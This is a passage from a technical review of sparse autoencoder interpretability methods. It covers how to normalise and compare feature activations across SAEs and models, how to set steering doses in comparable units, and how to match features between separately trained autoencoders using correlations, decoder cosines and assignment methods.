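| Percentile among firing tokens | share of non-zero activations below $f$ | corpus | 92nd | 93rd |
| Z-score, all tokens | $(f-\mu)/\sigma$ | corpus | 16.6 | 12.1 |
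| Z-score, firing tokens | $(f-m)/s$ | corpus | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Share of the token's total | $f_i\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert \big/ \sum_j f_j\lVert\mathbf{d}_j\rVert$ | weights and all activations on the token | 8% | 6% |
| On or off | $f>0$ | none | on | on |

The activation in A is higher than the activation in B on four scales and lower on another four, and the on-off comparison shows no difference. These results are all correct, because the scales measure different properties. For example, the feature in B adds a longer vector to the reconstruction, while the activation in A is further above the level at which its feature switches on.

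### Activation times decoder norm

Multiplying a feature's activation by its decoder norm removes the arbitrary scale factor and requires no text data. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) defines a feature's activation as this product.

Comparing activation magnitudes between separately trained SAEs requires this step. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random start, then rescaled every decoder direction to length 1. Features that reappeared in nearly every run fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 per cent for those that almost never reappeared. More of the recurring features also had very high mean activations when firing. The rescaling affects this comparison of mean activations but not the firing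 rates.

A TopK SAE could also use the product to select its features. If it ranks pre-activations multiplied by decoder norms, rescaling one feature no longer changes which $k$ features it keeps.

The result is still in the units of the model's activation vectors. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that the mean norm of these vectors on a set of prompts was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B, at the one layer studied in each. A contribution of length 10 would be 0.6 per cent of the mean norm in Qwen, 1.3 per cent in Gemma and 29 per cent in Llama. Dividing by the mean norm makes the lengths easier to compare, but here too the result depends on which tokens are used. In Qwen, the mean norm was only about 840 on the text the model generated.

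### Dividing by the JumpReLU threshold

A JumpReLU SAE provides another unit, the feature's own threshold. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, fold this threshold into the weights:

$$\mathbf{e}_i \to \frac{\mathbf{e}_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i \to \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_i \to \theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad \theta_i \to 1$$

This is the rescaling symmetry with $c = 1/\theta_i$, so the reconstruction stays the same. Every non-zero activation is now at least 1. In SAE A, the activation falls from 12 to 6 and the decoder norm rises from 1 to 2, so the contribution still has length 12. SAE B's threshold is already 1, so its activation and decoder norm don't change.

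Threshold units remove a feature's arbitrary factor and, if the thresholds scaled with the inputs, any overall factor in the inputs. They can be computed from the weights alone, but they don't work for every SAE. A plain ReLU or TopK SAE has no learned threshold, and in a BatchTopK SAE with one threshold for all features, folding divides every activation by the same number.

The threshold also depends on how sparse the developer made the SAE. In the one-feature example with an L0 penalty, the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Quadrupling $\lambda$ therefore doubles the threshold, so the same raw activation is half as large in threshold units.

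Thresholds can vary widely within one SAE. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, reports thresholds from 201 to 5,198 at layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B. A value of 1,000 is almost five times the lowest threshold but would be too low to activate the feature with the highest. The median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a feature at three times its threshold would be well above the median for that layer.

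### SAE Match

Balagansky and colleagues developed threshold folding for SAE Match, a method that pairs features from different layers of a model without running any text through it. The method looks for the one-to-one pairing that minimises the total squared difference between the features' weights. The main version uses both encoder and decoder weights, though decoder weights alone worked about as well. Using only encoder weights worked poorly.

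The Gemma 2 experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 features. In these SAEs, decoder norms are similar across layers, but the average threshold rises with the norms of the activation vectors. This is probably because Gemma Scope's released thresholds include the input scale, while its decoder directions don't. Folding the thresholds into the decoder directions restores the missing scale.

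It also changes what counts as a close match. For two unit-length decoder directions with cosine $\rho$ and thresholds $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the squared distance after folding is

$$(\theta_A - \theta_B)^2 + 2\,\theta_A\theta_B\,(1-\rho)$$

Before folding, the squared distance is $2(1-\rho)$. After folding, a pair that matches less well in direction can be closer than one that matches better. For example, a pair with cosine 0.5 and thresholds of 1 and 1 has a squared distance of 1, while a pair with cosine 0.9 and thresholds of 1 and 3 has a squared distance of 4.6.

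The one-to-one rule reduces this effect because the squared thresholds add up to the same total in every pairing. For the decoder weights, the best pairing then has the largest sum of $\theta_A\theta_B\rho$, so features with high thresholds influence it most.

To judge the matches, Balagansky and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the paired features' descriptions, which were written by a language model and published in the online directory Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini labelled each pair as the same, possibly the same or different. Each experiment involved about 1,600 judgements on 100 chains of matched features spanning 16 layers. They also measured a matching score, the probability that paired features were active together on real text.

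Folded matching did better than unfolded matching on the judge's labels and the matching score. It also had a lower squared error between paired weights, but this is much weaker evidence. Balagansky and colleagues always measured the error after folding, even for pairs they had matched without it. Folded matching directly minimises that error, so the comparison favours it. They used folded units because these reflect the scale of the actual reconstructions. The judge's labels are better evidence because the judge saw only descriptions, not weights.

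Another experiment used the matched features to skip a layer of the model. The SAE for one layer encoded the activation vector, and the decoder for the next layer turned the paired features back into a vector. From about layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But the resulting vectors approximated the next layer's activations only about as well as the earlier layer's own reconstruction did, and at lower layers they were worse.

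In the early layers, the judge labelled almost no pairs as the same, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. The matching score was also low in the early layers, though not zero. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to large differences in L0 between neighbouring SAEs. Choosing SAEs with more even L0 substantially improved their estimates of the next layer's vectors, which supports that explanation. But differences in L0 don't fully explain the results, because the listed values vary between 59 and 141 over layers 0 to 4 but stay between 68 and 77 from layer 5 to layer 10, where the judge still found few matches. Early features may also respond to several unrelated concepts, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

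In the later layers, matched features remained similar in meaning for about five layers. None of these tests measured whether a folded activation of 6 at one layer represents the same strength as a 6 at another. SAE Match gives evidence that threshold units help match features, but not that they make activation sizes comparable.

### Dividing by the maximum

Dividing an activation by the feature's maximum on a reference corpus puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. This cancels any multiplier on the activation, including one caused by longer input vectors. The method works for any type of SAE, but it requires running the model and the SAE on the corpus.

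A feature's maximum activation grows with the amount of text. In the exponential example, multiplying the number of tokens by 100 raises the expected maximum by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ times the mean height above the threshold. This mean height is 4 in SAE A and 1.5 in SAE B, so the maximum would rise from 40 to about 58 in A and from 15 to about 22 in B. If only B's maximum came from the larger corpus, the scaled activation in B would fall from 0.33 to 0.23, below the 0.30 in A. Even on one corpus, a feature that fires more often has more chances to reach an extreme value.

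The few extremely long activation vectors that Delisle and Tan studied may also set the maximum, which would push ordinary scaled activations close to zero. Filtering out those vectors first would help. Dividing by a high percentile, such as the 99.9th percentile of non-zero activations, is more stable than dividing by the maximum, because sampling more text makes the percentile estimate more accurate without systematically raising it.

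A value of 0.3 doesn't mean that a concept is 30 per cent present. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is best known for responding to the Golden Gate Bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that this description fits only the feature's strongest activations. By Anthropic's measure, the text at a median activation was irrelevant to the bridge. Two features could have the same top examples, and so the same label, but respond to different things at 0.3.

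### Percentiles

An activation's percentile is the share of the feature's non-zero activations on the corpus that are lower than it. Rescaling the activations, even unevenly, doesn't change their percentiles as long as the tokens keep the same ranking by activation, so percentiles can correct some distortions that a multiplier can't. For instance, they can correct the fixed subtraction in the one-feature example of shrinkage, but only for activations that remain above zero.

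But percentiles don't show how much stronger one activation is than another. In SAE A, activations of 25 and 40 are both above the 99th percentile, although the contribution at 40 is 60 per cent longer than the one at 25. Estimating high percentiles also requires many tokens on which the feature fires. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens has only about ten non-zero activations in a million-token corpus, too few to distinguish the 92nd percentile from the 93rd.

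Changing the threshold also changes the percentile, because it changes which tokens count as firing. If SAE A's threshold rose from 2 to 5, about half of its activations would become zero, and an unchanged activation of 12 would fall from the 92nd percentile to the 83rd. Ranking over all tokens avoids this, since an activation of 12 would be in the top 0.08 per cent of the corpus at either threshold. But this ranking puts every non-zero activation of a rare feature near the 100th percentile, and the result depends heavily on how often the feature fires.

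### Three kinds of z-score

A z-score gives the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Including the tokens where a feature is zero has a large effect, because they are usually the vast majority. With firing rate $p$, and mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ when firing,

$$\mu = pm, \qquad \sigma^2 = p\,(s^2 + m^2) - p^2m^2$$

When $p$ is small, $\sigma$ is roughly $\sqrt{p\,(s^2+m^2)}$, so a typical activation of size $m$ has a z-score of about

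$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(s/m)^2}}$$

If $s$ is half of $m$, this is about 9 for a feature that fires on 1 per cent of tokens and about 90 for one that fires on 0.01 per cent. The z-score over all tokens therefore mostly reflects how rarely a feature fires. In the worked example, the score is 16.6 in SAE A and 12.1 in SAE B. If the feature in B fired half as often, with the same mean and spread when active, its score would rise to 17.1, higher than the score in A.

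Using only firing tokens removes this effect and compares an activation with the feature's usual active level. The score also corrects for differences in spread, so it cancels both a multiplier and a fixed shift in the non-zero activations. It works less well for skewed distributions, where values one standard deviation above the mean are much more common than values one standard deviation below. An activation below the mean has a negative score even though the feature is on. It is best not to score tokens where the feature is off, since treating their zeros like any other value would give $-1.5$ in A and $-1.67$ in B.

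Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen calculated z-scores across features instead of tokens. They wanted to find features linked to the vocabulary that small chat models use when asked about themselves. For each feature, they took the difference in mean activation between answers that used this vocabulary and answers that didn't, and between answers that used it and ordinary tasks such as recipes. They converted each difference to a z-score using its mean and standard deviation over all features, then averaged the two z-scores.

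This procedure puts the two differences on a common scale, but it doesn't give the features a common unit. If one feature's activations were ten times as large, its differences would be too, and it would rank higher. The procedure is suitable for ranking features within an SAE with equal decoder norms, when longer contribution vectors should count for more.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen went back to raw differences for a permutation test, in which they shuffled the answers between groups 200 times to find how large a difference could arise by chance. Under shuffling, the spread across features was mostly noise, and dividing by it inflated the scores. The feature with the largest raw difference did not rank first by z-score, although the z-score ranking also used another comparison.

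### Share of total activation

Dividing a feature's contribution length by the sum of the contribution lengths of all active features gives its share of the token's total, without needing a reference corpus. Using shares also reduces the dependence on token norms that Naihin and Stambler object to. Scaling each feature by a constant cannot remove that dependence. If a token's norm doubles and the biases are negligible, every contribution doubles and the shares stay the same.

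The share depends on how the dictionary divides up concepts. In the earlier pet example, the dog feature's share on the word "dog" is 43 per cent (3 out of 7) with separate features and 100 per cent with splitting. A higher L0 also usually lowers each feature's share, because the total includes more contributions.

A different kind of share measures how selective a feature is for one concept. A comment under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests adding up the feature's activations on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and dividing by the sum of all its activations. The feature's unit cancels because it appears in both sums. Strong activations count for more than weak ones, which makes sense if, as the commenter says, removing weak activations does less harm to the model's predictions. Adding more text about the bridge to the corpus raises the share.

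### Reduction to on or off

The simplest way to avoid units is to record only whether a feature is active. Two texts can then be compared by Jaccard overlap, the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one:

$$J = \frac{|F_1 \cap F_2|}{|F_1 \cup F_2|}$$

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used the same activation threshold for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In every model and at every layer tested, it counted a feature as active if its activation at the last token exceeded 0.1. The study compared Serbian sentences in the Latin and Cyrillic scripts, which correspond almost exactly letter by letter. Averaged over the models, the overlap in active features was 0.58 for the same sentence in both scripts and 0.28 for unrelated sentences.

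The shared cutoff of 0.1 probably wasn't a common standard of intensity here. Karne describes 0.1 as the JumpReLU threshold, but the later study of feature labels found no threshold below 201 at layer 31 of the 27-billion-parameter model. The later study's SAEs had fewer features and a lower L0, so their thresholds may differ from those of the SAEs Karne used. If the thresholds in Karne's SAEs were also well above 0.1, every non-zero activation passed the cutoff, which then tested only whether a feature was active. In an SAE with typical activations of 0.05, the same cutoff would discard most of the activity.

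Overlap scores also have a problem of scale. As the models grew from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for the same sentence but fell from about 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated sentences. One correction is to subtract the unrelated overlap and divide by the largest possible gain, $1 - J_{\text{unrelated}}$. This gives about 0.14 for the smallest model and 0.56 for the largest, a much bigger increase than in the raw same-sentence scores. The number of active features also limits the score. If 20 features are active on one text and 60 on another, their overlap can't exceed 0.33.

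In these studies, Jaccard overlap always compares two texts within one SAE. Across separately trained SAEs, someone would first have to match the features.

The on-off comparison also hides how close a feature is to its threshold. In Karne's study of labels, 11.6 per cent of active features were within 10 per cent of their thresholds, so a slightly weaker signal would have switched them off. A feature just below its threshold looks the same as one that doesn't respond at all, but checking the pre-activation would distinguish them.

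### Choosing the reference corpus

Maxima, percentiles and z-scores all depend on the text used to compute them, so the choice of text can favour one model. In the study of labels, Karne selected features that responded to the same content in English and Russian, then tested them on Serbian translations. At layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, the features failed to fire in 25.6 per cent of cases in the Latin script and 34.6 per cent in Cyrillic, although the sentences were otherwise identical. A Cyrillic corpus would therefore give these features lower firing rates than a Latin-script one, and the size of the drop might differ between two models trained on different amounts of Cyrillic text.

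Giving each model its own scale factor can hide a real difference, whether the models read separate corpora or the same text. Suppose a model's refusal feature becomes twice as active on every relevant prompt after further training. Its median, maximum and standard deviation when firing also double. Scaling the old activations by the old statistics and the new ones by the new statistics gives identical results, so the increase disappears. Measuring an overall increase requires using the same scale factor for both models.

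When a cutoff is calibrated in one place and used everywhere else, it is important to test how much the results depend on the calibration. Liu and Deng (2026) ran such a test in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, using scores computed from weights instead of activations. They set each cutoff at the 50th percentile of one layer, applied the resulting values to all layers, and repeated the analysis with percentiles from 25 to 75. For scores based on the tokens a feature promotes, the pattern across layers hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. For scores based on the tokens that activate a feature, the lowest correlation was 0.72. Liu and Deng kept the calibration layer fixed, so they did not test how much the choice of layer matters. A study of feature activations could similarly repeat its analysis with several reference corpora.

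### Steering doses in standard units

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a feature's decoder direction to the model's activation vectors or by clamping the feature to a chosen value. The dose, meaning the amount added or the clamped value, depends on units, as any other activation does. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) clamped Gemma 2 features to values from 100 to 575, while *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) used doses from 0.34 to 1.12 for its 16 Llama-3.1-8B features. These numbers don't show that Gemma needs stronger steering, because the models' activation vectors and the SAEs' conventions differ.

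In the worked example, a raw dose of 10 pushes the activation vector three times as far in SAE B as in SAE A. Standard units make the distances more similar. A dose of one maximum pushes the vector by 40 in A and 45 in B, and a dose of one median pushes it by 5 in A and 6 in B.

*CorrSteer* (2025) sets the steering dose for a feature to its mean activation over samples where the model succeeded at the task, which keeps the intervention close to the feature's natural range. If the feature is zero on many of those samples, the zeros lower the mean, and the dose can be well below the feature's usual level when active. *Behavioral Compositionality* takes its doses from CorrSteer's published values.

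Multiples of the maximum are often far outside the natural range. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration clamped the feature to ten times its maximum, so its effect is weak evidence of what ordinary activations do. Guo and colleagues predicted the effect of steering from the model's gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes. The predictions closely matched the effects of small steps. Even at steering strengths scaled to each feature's maximum, they were more accurate than predictions from a linear probe.

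Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used unit-length decoder directions and set their doses according to the norm of the activation vectors. The largest doses were 1,000 for Qwen, 400 for Gemma and 10 for Llama, which were about 63, 52 and 29 per cent of the mean activation norms on their prompts. The doses are much closer on this scale than in raw units.

Equal doses on any of these scales can still have different effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that strengthening a Qwen feature labelled as an AI's disclaimer about itself made such disclaimers less common. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Adding 500 along the feature's direction reduced this to 34.4 per cent, and adding 1,000 reduced it to zero. The model switched to a contemplative style, though most of these answers became repetitive.

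A longer contribution doesn't guarantee a larger effect. Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing one feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing another raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, although the change to the activation vectors was only a quarter as long. They picked this example after the main analysis, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) links some of the variation to geometry. It compares two features, one whose decoder direction had many close neighbours and one with few. The first needed a much smaller dose to reach the same level of refusal.

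For this reason, Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench, a steering benchmark on which SAEs had done poorly, used one strength for all features. They generated 20 responses at each of 20 strengths, selected the best strength for each feature, and measured the result on separate responses. SAEs then performed almost as well as the benchmark's baseline for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still worse than prompting. They also changed how they selected and labelled the features, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the individual strengths.

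## Matching features between separately trained autoencoders

Because feature indices don't correspond across separately trained SAEs, researchers have to find matching pairs of features before they can compare activations. They do this by comparing either the tokens on which features fire or the features' directions. The two methods can produce different matches, and many features have no good match under either.

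### Correlating activations on the same text

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, match features across language models as follows:

1. Run the same text through both models and their SAEs, recording every feature's activation at every token.
2. Line up the tokens. Lan and colleagues compare only models that split text into tokens in the same way, so each position holds the same piece of text in both.
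3. Correlate each feature in SAE A with every feature in SAE B.
4. Pair each A feature with the B feature that has the highest correlation.
5. Discard poor pairs. Lan and colleagues drop features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and cases where several features chose the same partner. About 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs remain.

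The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For features with activations $f$ and $g$, means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$,

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mu_f)(g-\mu_g)\big]}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_g}$$

Multiplying $g$ by a positive constant multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by that constant, and adding a constant changes neither. Activations of 2, 4 and 6 in one SAE and 1, 2 and 3 in another therefore have a correlation of 1. This helps with matching because the arbitrary scale factor cancels, but the correlation can't show which model represents a concept more strongly. If model B represented French half as strongly as model A on every token, the correlation would still be 1.

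### The effect of zeros

Most features are zero on nearly every token, and these zeros can dominate the correlation. Suppose two features fire on the same small share of tokens, with the same mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ when active. If $r_{\text{on}}$ is the correlation between their strengths on those tokens, the correlation over all tokens is approximately

$$r \approx \frac{m^2 + r_{\text{on}}\,s^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

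If the strengths are unrelated, $r_{\text{on}}$ is zero, but $r$ is still 0.8 when $s$ is half of $m$ and 0.5 when $s$ equals $m$. Two features can therefore have a high correlation just because they switch on together.

Two features can also have a correlation of about 0.5 over a large corpus if they always fire at the same fixed strength but share only half of their firing tokens. Leaving out the tokens where both are zero changes the correlation to $-0.5$, because in the remaining tokens one feature is often on when the other is off. Leaving out every token where either is zero hides the mismatch. It is clearer to report both the overlap in firing tokens and the correlation on tokens where both features are active.

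Spearman's rank correlation replaces each activation with its rank so, like percentiles, it isn't affected by uneven rescaling that preserves the order. But ranking over all tokens makes the problem with zeros worse. If a feature fires on 1 per cent of tokens, all its non-zero activations are in the top 1 per cent of ranks, while the zeros share a rank near the middle. Two such features that fire on the same tokens would have a rank correlation above 0.999 even if their strengths were unrelated. Rank correlation is more informative when computed only on tokens where both features are active.

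### Comparing directions

Features can also be matched from their weights, without any text, using the cosine similarity between their decoder directions. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on decoder norms, so the arbitrary factor cancels here too. But both directions must be in the same activation space, as with two SAEs trained on the same layer of one model with compatible input scaling. For separately trained models, the cosine is meaningless even if their vectors have the same number of entries, because the first entry in one model has no particular relation to the first entry in the other.

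Decoder directions don't show when features fire, so matching by decoder alone can miss absorption, as with the earlier pet feature that didn't fire on "dog".

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore matches encoders and decoders separately. It counts a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. That cutoff is far above chance in a high-dimensional space. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space, the best match for a given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.14.

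### Best match or one-to-one assignment

The simplest rule gives each feature its most similar counterpart, even if another feature has already chosen it. One-to-one assignment instead uses each counterpart once and maximises the total similarity, usually with a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm. The results can differ, as in this invented table of cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
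| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

The best-match rule pairs both A1 and A2 with B1. One-to-one assignment pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that gives a total of 1.65, compared with 1.00 for the other possible pairing.

Best match is faster and allows for splitting, because several features can share a partner, but the result depends on which SAE the search starts from. One-to-one assignment is symmetrical, but it forces every feature into a pair, so it needs a cutoff to remove poor matches. The choice of method makes little difference when comparing SAEs trained with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matched features either way, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the sets of features matched by each method had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical.

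### Agreement between training runs

Two SAEs can learn different features even when they differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and found that they shared 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Agreement rose with longer training but fell with larger dictionaries and higher $k$.

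Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and its explanation scored 0.91 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The algorithm paired this feature with a punctuation feature whose explanation scored 0.46. A missing match therefore doesn't show that a feature is meaningless, or that the model lacks the concept.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappeared across their 96 GPT-2 SAEs and found an average of about 75 per cent. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. Their figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose partly because Gerasimov and colleagues match only decoders, but the model, layer and dictionary size also differ. The table shows their results for four types of SAE with 16,384 features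 and similar L0.

| SAE | L0 | FVE | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 SAE is the most stable but has the poorest reconstruction. Reconstruction quality doesn't explain the whole difference in stability, because a TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 and an FVE of 0.862 had 5.3 per cent unstable features, while an L1 SAE with an FVE of 0.856 had 0.6 per cent. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the main TopK SAE, but that share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

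The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples of Gemma 2 2B activations with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. In the table, "same partner" means the encoder and decoder matchings agree, and "shared" also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7.

| Training tokens | L1, same partner | L1, shared | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared |
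|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

The small-sample SAEs often reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the large-sample ones, so good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features. Agreement on which features match is also weak evidence, since one matched pair with moderate cosine similarities consisted of a feature for medical topics and one for mathematical expressions and code.

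The runs probably started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues list, the features have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely with independent starts. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the shared start, and the figures can't be used to predict how well SAEs with different seeds would match.

### PW-MCC

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure agreement between runs, and propose the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC). Despite its name, it uses decoder directions instead of activations. For two dictionaries with $M$ features each, it is the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one assignment $\pi$:

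$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\left|\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\right|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\|}$$

A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their features. Taking the absolute value also counts two features that point in opposite directions as a perfect match. That is questionable for SAEs, since feature activations are never negative, so two such features would push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

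Song and colleagues reached an average cosine of about 0.80 between paired features from TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations, and argue that high consistency is achievable. Many features could still lack a close match. For example, the average would also be about 0.80 if three-quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.97 and the rest 0.3. The distribution of cosines, or the share above a cutoff, is more useful for comparing individual features.

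A theorem shows that sparsity can make a dictionary unique. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $k$ features, and no two different combinations of $k$ features give the same vector. Then, with enough varied data, only one dictionary fits, apart from the order and scale of its features. The number of examples the theorem proves sufficient is very large (940,800 for a dictionary of 16 features with three active), and real activation vectors are not exact sparse sums. Separately trained autoencoders could therefore learn the same features in principle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a language model.

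In a synthetic test with 16 known features in eight dimensions, a TopK SAE scored 0.97 at recovering the true directions and an L1 SAE scored 0.63. With so few dimensions, even two unrelated random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.6 by a rough calculation, so the L1 SAE did little better than chance. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite ranking on language models, with L1 more consistent than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. TopK had the correct dictionary size and the correct $k$ in the synthetic test, but nobody knows these values for a real model.

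### Stable subspaces with unstable features

Two SAEs can represent the same part of the activation space without sharing a single feature. Suppose the features in one SAE are the three axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, while another run learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2,2,-1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1,2,2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$$

These directions are also perpendicular and of length 1. No direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so no features match at a cutoff of 0.7. But both sets reconstruct the vector $(4,4,1)$ exactly, with activations of 4, 4 and 1 in the first SAE and 5, 2 and 2 in the second.

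Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in synthetic data. They placed 80 features throughout a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs recovered the plane itself much more consistently. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable features from one run accounted for the unstable features from another run almost as well as for those from the first.

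The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the synthetic one. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features occupied about 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, and the stable features about 80 per cent. The unstable features still spanned more than 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so two runs can share that subspace and differ considerably within it. Removing unstable features also did much less damage to reconstruction and next-word prediction than removing stable ones. For an unstable feature, comparing the summed contribution of a group therefore makes more sense than looking for a single partner.

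### Matches across models

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) matched features between models with different activation spaces by correlating the features' activations. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a model of similar size that uses the Mamba architecture. They trained L1 SAEs with 24,576 features at every layer of both models and ran them on 1 million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they found the highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

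The average correlation between matched Pythia and Mamba features was 0.74. For comparison, Wang and colleagues repeated the search in two easier settings. A second Pythia model trained from a different seed gave 0.76, and a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia model gave 0.81. Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect correlation therefore appears even when both sets of SAEs are trained on the same model. The Mamba score may be slightly inflated, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidate features. Correlating individual neurons instead of SAE features gave almost no similarity.

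The average correlation describes simple features better than complex ones. Pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, such as a particular word, digit or punctuation mark. More complex pairs usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because both features responded to the same theme but were strongest on different examples. Comparing concept strength would be most interesting for these complex features, but their activation sizes agree least.

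Lan and colleagues then compared how the paired features are arranged in each model. Their main measure, SVCCA, is based on linear patterns that the two sets of decoder directions have in common, so the models don't need to share a space. For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A second measure, based on the distances between features within each model, was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings.

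So the matched features have related arrangements, but these scores cover only the minority that passed the filters. The scores are also weak evidence about individual pairs. In some layer comparisons, features with an average correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA near 0.03. The Gemma matching used 22,500 tokens, so a feature that fires once in 1,000 tokens had only about 22 non-zero activations.

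### Controls for a match

Matching each feature to the most correlated of thousands of candidates produces some high correlations by chance, especially for rare features. Recomputing the correlations on text not used for matching removes this selection bias. Random pairings give a lower baseline, but they don't involve a search for the best match. A stricter baseline shuffles the texts for one model and repeats the whole search.

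A second SAE trained on the same model from a different seed provides an upper reference point for correlations between features in different models. A correlation of 0.6 between a feature and its match in another model is poor if the feature has a correlation of 0.95 with its counterpart in the second SAE, but about as good as can be expected if that correlation is only 0.62.

The second SAE must start from independent random weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Gemma Scope's developers that every SAE in the suite started from the same seed. They warn that SAE Match's success in matching features between layers probably depends on the shared seed.

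The most demanding check is whether matched features have the same effect on the model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 features from each and matched them to features in the other four by decoder cosine. Li then removed the contributions of each feature and its match separately, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output on held-out images. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the original feature.

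The pass rates were 12, 41 and 70 per cent. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or matched features to SAEs with random decoder directions. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 still failed. Li also tried replacing the partner with a weighted sum of contributions from all the features in the second SAE, but few of the weaker matches then passed.

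Li's formula for the mismatch between two features' contributions separates the reasons for failure. With unit-length decoders it is

$$1 + q^2 - 2qc\rho$$

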